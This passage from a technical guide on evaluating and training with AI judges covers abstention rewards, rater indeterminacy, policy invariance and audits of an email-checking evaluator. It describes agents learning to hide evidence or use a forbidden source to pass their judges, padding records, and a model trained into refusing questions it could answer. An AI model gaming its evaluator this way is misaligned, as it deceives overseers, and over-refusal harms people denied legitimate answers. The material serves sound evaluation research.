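Penalising doubtful cases can also make an agent give up on a whole category of them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a judge model accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One strict judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving the answer a 96% chance of being correct.

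The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that one model answered correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, when tested on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased those answers.

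To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers by hand. The model refused 5% of questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges had the same doubt. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall abstention rate revealed the problem.

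An evaluator of emails could cause the same kind of damage. Suppose the evaluator mostly abstains on couples who don't record their relationship, and each abstention earns the agent slightly less reward than asking would. The agent may then stop passing on news for all such couples, even when it has good evidence of who they are. Yue and Vance recommend counting, by category, a judge's rejections before training and the agent's refusals afterwards. Their experiments used short factual questions, and their one attempt to extend the result to another kind of refusal was inconclusive. Nobody knows yet how strong the effect is for moral verdicts.

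They also found that, without a judge, a model can learn about as well from its own majority answer over 32 attempts as from an answer key. That probably wouldn't work for Daniel's email, because all 32 attempts may make the same assumption about who he is.

### Leaving abstained cases out

The developer can instead exclude from training every attempt on which the evaluator abstained. This avoids punishing honest agents but doesn't remove the advantage of hiding the card. Training makes openly wrong messages less likely but doesn't discourage concealed ones, so a growing share of the wrong messages may be concealed.

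Dropping a case also differs from giving it a reward of 0. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study agents that cannot always observe their rewards, and mark an unobserved reward as missing. The action still had a true value, but the agent didn't learn it. In one example, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one farther away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about everything it hasn't seen keeps taking the nearer coin and never finds out that the other is worth more. An email agent could get stuck in the same way if asking the woman carries a small penalty and is the only way to get a real verdict. It may never ask, and so never learn which of its messages were wrong.

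In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent looks for hidden rewards for a while and then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. This provably leads to the best possible worst-case outcome, but it can rule out a good action forever. For example, the email agent would never write to anyone whose role it couldn't prove.

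A developer could also fill in the missing rewards with estimates from similar cases, an approach that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explores. The estimates would be too high here if the cases with a visible card mostly involve husbands and the agent tends to leave out the managers.

It may be better to reduce abstentions. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to gather missing evidence before it gives a reward, and the judge receives its lowest reward if it ends without a verdict. This penalty makes sense in the paper's tests, where every task has a recorded outcome. An evaluator trained this way on cases like Daniel's would learn to guess, because the missing fact may not exist in any file.

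### Rewarding the record separately

The last column of the earlier table adds a reward for a complete record, whatever the verdict on the agent's action. An agent that has told the manager earns 0 if it includes the card and −0.25 if it omits the card. When an abstention scores −0.25, any record reward above 0.75 makes including the card the better choice. The reward doesn't make wrong messages worthwhile, because an agent that asks first and keeps a complete record earns it too.

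The record reward works only if something other than the agent can check that the record is complete. The small lookup program suggested earlier would be enough, and an honest agent without a card could then earn the reward too. The developer should require the lookup for every message with medical details, because an agent that only has to report what it knows may learn not to open the card.

Software can also produce the record that the judge reads. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents for education, the judge reads the saved files, event logs and results of the agent's tools instead of relying on the agent's account of its work. Automatic checks determine 70% of the reward, and the judge's opinion of quality determines the other 30%. If the checks find a critical violation, the whole reward is zero, so a well-written reply cannot make up for damaged files.

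The best evidence for a separate reward comes from experiments by Li and colleagues, who penalised misconduct instead of rewarding disclosure. One model read the agent's full log and quoted any sign of deception. Software checked that the quotations were genuine, and another model judged whether they supported the accusation. If they did, the agent received a penalty larger than the maximum reward for the task. Use of the forbidden source fell to zero in all three models trained as agents, and they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training.

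The second model had to keep learning during training. When the researchers left it unchanged, the agents still used the forbidden source in 25% to 97% of cases. Even a model that keeps learning can quote only what is in the log, so the method would catch an agent that read Daniel's card and hid it, but not one that never knew who he was. Other researchers reward agents separately for confessing, but Li and colleagues note that this depends on the agent recognising its own faults.

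Rewarding an agent for good records can also teach it to pad them. In all eight runs where Yue and Vance used a judge that favoured long answers, the trained model also gave longer answers to new questions. An evaluator that favours thorough-looking records would probably get pages of explanation, which is another case of overjustification. The reward should depend on whether the record answers the questions on the list of decisive facts, and extra length should not increase it.

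## Testing the evaluator

Builders usually test an evaluator by asking several people to label each case, treating the majority's answer as correct, and counting how often the evaluator agrees. On emails like the one to Daniel, a high score may only mean that the evaluator makes the same assumption as the labellers, who didn't know who Daniel was but probably had to choose between "acceptable" and "wrong" on the labelling form. The guarantees for abstaining have the same limitation.

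### When labellers have to choose

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how forced choices distort these tests. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably give a case more than one rating. Under forced choice, the rater has to pick one. The alternative is to let the rater mark every rating that seems reasonable, and the marked ratings are called a response set. For the email, the response set could be "acceptable", "wrong" or both. A forced choice of "acceptable" doesn't show whether the rater also found "wrong" reasonable.

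In an invented example, a builder tests two evaluators on 100 emails. In 60 of them the record shows who the recipient is, and the other 40 are like Daniel's. People consider either verdict reasonable for those 40, but most pick "acceptable" if they have to choose.

| | 60 clear emails | 40 unclear emails, one verdict | 40 unclear emails, every reasonable verdict | Agreement, one verdict | Agreement, every reasonable verdict |
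|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Acceptable | Both | – | – |
| Evaluator A | Agrees on 54 | Acceptable | Acceptable only | 94% | 54% |
| Evaluator B | Agrees on 60 | Wrong | Both | 60% | 100% |

B makes no mistakes on the clear emails and identifies every doubtful one. It differs from people only in the answer it gives on doubtful emails when it has to choose, but that difference makes A look far better in a forced-choice test.

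A builder can't recover the response sets from forced choices alone. Let β be the chance that someone who picked "acceptable" would also have marked "wrong" as reasonable. The share of people who consider "wrong" reasonable is then

P("wrong" is reasonable) = P(picked "wrong") + β × P(picked "acceptable")

Suppose 20% of people pick "wrong" for an email in a forced choice, and β is the fraction of the others who might also reasonably call it wrong. The total share who might reasonably call it wrong is then 44% if β is 0.3 and 60% if β is 0.5. A rule that flags emails when this share is at least half would flag the email only in the second case, although the forced-choice labels are identical in both.

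Guerdan and colleagues used nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is fluent. For each of several measures of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best, then checked how closely its filtering of outputs matched people's and how accurately it estimated how common a property is. Some measures, such as the share of matching answers and Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), compare single ratings. Others compare the whole spread of forced choices, and two use response sets. Judges selected with forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports that on the fluency task, the judge selected with one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent texts by 28 percentage points more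 than the best judge did.

Guerdan and colleagues, however, had only forced-choice labels from people, not response sets, so they tried a range of values for β based on how the models behaved. The results show how badly a builder could choose, but not how often that happens.

They first recommend avoiding the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option to the form. Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets. If forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 cases did almost as well in their experiments as having response sets for every case. A builder with only forced-choice labels should compare the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, preferably using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human answers to the judge's.

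A single "maybe" is too coarse for an evaluator of agents. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. The form for Daniel's email should similarly have separate options for "I would need to know who he is" and "people who know everything could still disagree". These options won't help if it never occurs to the labellers that Daniel could be a manager, so the builder still needs labels from people who know whether he is one.

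### Strict and lenient labels

Doubtful cases can also be labelled under more than one standard. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 records of agents at work, by running three models on four existing benchmarks. Human experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and flagged the doubtful ones. Of the records, 1,476 concern harm that the agent causes without being attacked. The experts relabelled the doubtful ones in this group under a strict standard and again under a lenient one, and left the other labels unchanged.

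The choice of standard changes which model looks best. These are the accuracies of three of the judges:

| Judge | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% |

Claude ranks first on the strict labels and last on the lenient ones. The judges used the same prompt template throughout, so each score partly reflects how well the model's own strictness matched the labels. Claude was the least likely to miss an unsafe record, which helps its score under a strict standard but hurts it under a lenient one.

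A builder therefore has to choose a standard and convey it to the evaluator. The system that Luo and colleagues propose does this by showing the evaluator similar past cases, along with reasoning that leads to their known labels. With these examples, Gemini scored 91.3% on the strict labels and 91.4% on the lenient ones.

The two labels don't record why a case was doubtful. If experts marked the email to Daniel "unsafe" under the strict standard, they might think that even a husband shouldn't be told the reason, or they might have held it against the agent that they didn't know who Daniel was. Learning who he is would resolve the doubt only in the second case.

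### Changing the policy's wording

An evaluator given a written standard should respond to what the standard requires, regardless of its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) call this policy invariance in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They tested it on records from ASSEBench and another collection, R-Judge, by rewriting the policy and keeping the records unchanged.

Some rewrites deliberately loosened the standard, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". When four small, inexpensive models judged 200 ASSEBench records, this changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 398 changes, 397 were from unsafe to safe, so the models clearly responded to the new standard.

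Other rewrites kept the meaning. They rearranged sentences, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. These should change nothing, but a model's verdict can also change when nobody has touched the policy. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models' scores vary considerably from run to run. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the original policy three times and subtracted that variation:

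excess = P(verdict changes after a rewrite) − P(verdict changes on a rerun)

Without subtracting the rerun rate, GPT-5.4 mini would have looked the least stable. It changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% on plain reruns, so its average excess was 1.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% on reruns, and its excess was 3.6 points. Weng and colleagues report a largest excess of 9.1 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after the exceptions were moved to the front, but their detailed results include an excess of 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash after changes to sentence structure.

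Reruns account for chance, but the researchers also had to check that rewording the standard didn't change it. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including its exceptions, its burden of proof and the level of risk it tolerated. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. The direction of the verdict changes is another clue, since a looser standard should shift verdicts in one direction. The kind of case affected is also a clue, because rewording should not change the verdict when the answer is obvious.

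For each of the four models Weng and colleagues tested, loosening the standard changed at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive harmless rewrite did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

They also report that 18% to 43% of all changes were "unreasonable", meaning that they happened on clear cases after a harmless rewrite. But half of their ASSEBench sample was clear and three of the five main rewrites were harmless, so changes scattered at random would give roughly 30%. The figure was 31% even for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that had no excess. These results are poor evidence that the rewording caused the changes, though they do suggest that the models change their judgments about as often on clear cases as on doubtful ones.

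A builder should run this test on the policy the evaluator will use. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest excess of the four models under one policy and the largest under another.

### Changing only the permission

AuthorizationPairs, the benchmark behind the earlier example of blocked actions that nobody had condemned, keeps the policy and the action fixed within each of its 50 scenarios. Each scenario has four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission, such as who granted it, how far it extends or whether somebody has withdrawn it. Half of the 200 contexts permit the action, so an evaluator that always gives the same answer gets half right. The two permitting contexts in a scenario often rest on different grounds, such as a direct grant and an accepted handover. Three security experts labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of them.

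Jing and colleagues tested eight evaluators on 160 of the contexts, 80 of each kind. Five of them show the spread of results:

| Evaluator | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Permitted actions allowed (of 80) | Failed outputs (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |

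PolicyGuard allowed 93 actions, and its output failed on the other 67. It never returned a readable denial, so it stopped forbidden actions only when its output failed. The unreadable reports described earlier recurred in three repeated runs, with between 117 and 124 of Qwen3.5-9B's 160 structured reports unusable. The larger Qwen model, without its reasoning mode, failed on 48 to 50. A fixed format removed the failures in both models.

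Despite its perfect score elsewhere, Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests among the 1,215 taken from public examples of access rules. This explains why it vetoed 171 lawful requests to prevent one wrong approval when it was the second reviewer in the earlier example. When Qwen3.5-27B instead checked the approvals of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, it prevented 260 of 261 wrong approvals and vetoed only eight lawful requests. A builder needs to know which mistakes each reviewer makes to judge whether a second one is worth having.

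Totals can also hide harm. When Jing and colleagues replaced a simple allow-or-block answer with the fixed-format report, the number of actions Qwen3.5-9B permitted rose from 60 to 71. It permitted 13 new actions but no longer permitted two others, including a refund that an employee was entitled to pay. The researchers recommend listing in advance the lawful requests that must keep working and checking each one after every change to the evaluator.

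AuthorizationPairs nearly always supplies the evidence that settles the case, so it tests whether an evaluator uses a decisive fact but not whether the evaluator notices that one is missing. A builder has to add cases to test that.

### A test for the email evaluator

The builder can start with 100 emails that contain medical news and write four versions of each record. One version has "husband" on the contact card and another has "manager", with everything else unchanged. The other two apply the deletion test to the "husband" record by removing the card from one and a newsletter from the other. People who have read the card label the versions that include it. The results here are invented.

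| Record | Right answer | Cleared | Condemned | Abstained | Failed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card says "husband" | Acceptable | 82 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Card says "manager" | Wrong | 12 | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| Card removed | No plain verdict | 61 | 9 | 26 | 4 |
| Newsletter removed | Acceptable | 81 | 7 | 8 | 4 |

This evaluator makes 12 false clearances and six false condemnations when it can read the card. Its worst result is in the third row, where it gives a plain verdict on 70 emails without knowing who the recipient is. This is unsurprising, since models often fail to answer "not enough information" even when the instructions allow it. Removing the newsletter makes almost no difference, so the missing card causes the extra abstentions in the third row.

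The builder should count each kind of result separately, including failed outputs that the email program blocks by default. Mistakes should be reported both as a share of all cases and as a share of the cases the evaluator decided, because an evaluator can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more often. Here, false clearances are 12% of all emails to managers and 14% of those the evaluator decided.

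The evaluator should get credit for a pair only if it is right about both the husband and the manager. It was right 82 times in one row and 74 times in the other, so it could have got anywhere from 56 to 74 emails right in both versions.

The builder then reruns everything, once with the same policy and once with a reworded one, to separate chance from sensitivity to wording. According to a formula that Weng and colleagues give, if 5% of verdicts change by chance, it takes about 185 cases to reliably detect an excess of five percentage points and about 477 to detect an excess of three. Four versions of the same email don't count as four cases, because they have so much in common.

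All of these counts should also be made separately for each community whose mail the evaluator will judge, using labels from people who know its customs. An evaluator that wrongly condemns 8% of 1,000 acceptable emails could be condemning 5% of the 900 from one community and 35% of the 100 from another. The benchmarks in this section wouldn't reveal such a gap. ASSEBench is entirely in English, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that people in medicine, law or finance might read some of their policies differently from the security experts who labelled them.

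Each bad pattern has a likely explanation:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same verdict for "husband" and "manager" | The card doesn't reach the evaluator, or the evaluator ignores it |
| Right with either card, but "acceptable" without one | The evaluator assumes a harmless recipient |
| As many abstentions without the newsletter as without the card | It reacts to any gap, or abstains more or less at random |
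| Many more changes after a rewording than on a rerun | The phrasing of the policy affects the verdict |
| Few false clearances but many failed outputs | The software is blocking actions that the evaluator never judged |
| Many false condemnations in one community | The evaluator applies another community's customs |
| Many abstentions in one community | Its records more often lack the fact, or the evaluator has seen few cases like them |
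| Good test results but many mistakes in real use | Real emails differ from the test emails, or agents have learned what gets through |

If the verdict is the same for both cards, then before retraining anything, the builder should check the exact text that the evaluator received, since a program that shortens long records may have cut the card out.

### Finding out the fact later

Written test cases can't show how often real recipients turn out to be managers. To learn that, the builder needs someone to audit a random sample of past cases and find out the missing fact in each. The woman can say who Daniel is in a few seconds, and the auditor can ask her without reading her email.

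The sample has to include emails the evaluator condemned as well as those it confidently cleared. Suppose the evaluator clears 9,000 emails in a month and condemns 1,000, and the builder audits 100 of each. The audit finds that 5 of the cleared emails were wrong to send and 40 of the condemned ones were acceptable. Scaled up to the full month, that is about 450 false clearances and 400 false condemnations, or 8.5% of all verdicts. Dividing the 45 mistakes by the 200 audited emails would give 22.5%, which is far too high because the audit covered a much larger share of the condemned emails, where mistakes were more common.

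Audits also supply the probability needed for the earlier cost calculations. If 24 of 200 randomly chosen emails with an unknown recipient were wrong to send, the best estimate is 12%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 17%. In the earlier example, review was worthwhile only above 15%, which is within that range, so a larger audit would be sensible before the builder stops reviewing these emails. If an agent is learning from the verdicts, the share may also rise over time, so one audit isn't enough.

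For each mistake, the auditor should check the original record to see what the evaluator could have known. Suppose three of the five wrongly cleared emails were replies to a message signed "Head of Operations". The evaluator missed evidence that the recipient was a manager, which better instructions or a stronger model might fix. If the records of the other two contained no clue, a stronger model would have had no more evidence to use, so the builder has to change the default rule or give the evaluator a way to look up the recipient.
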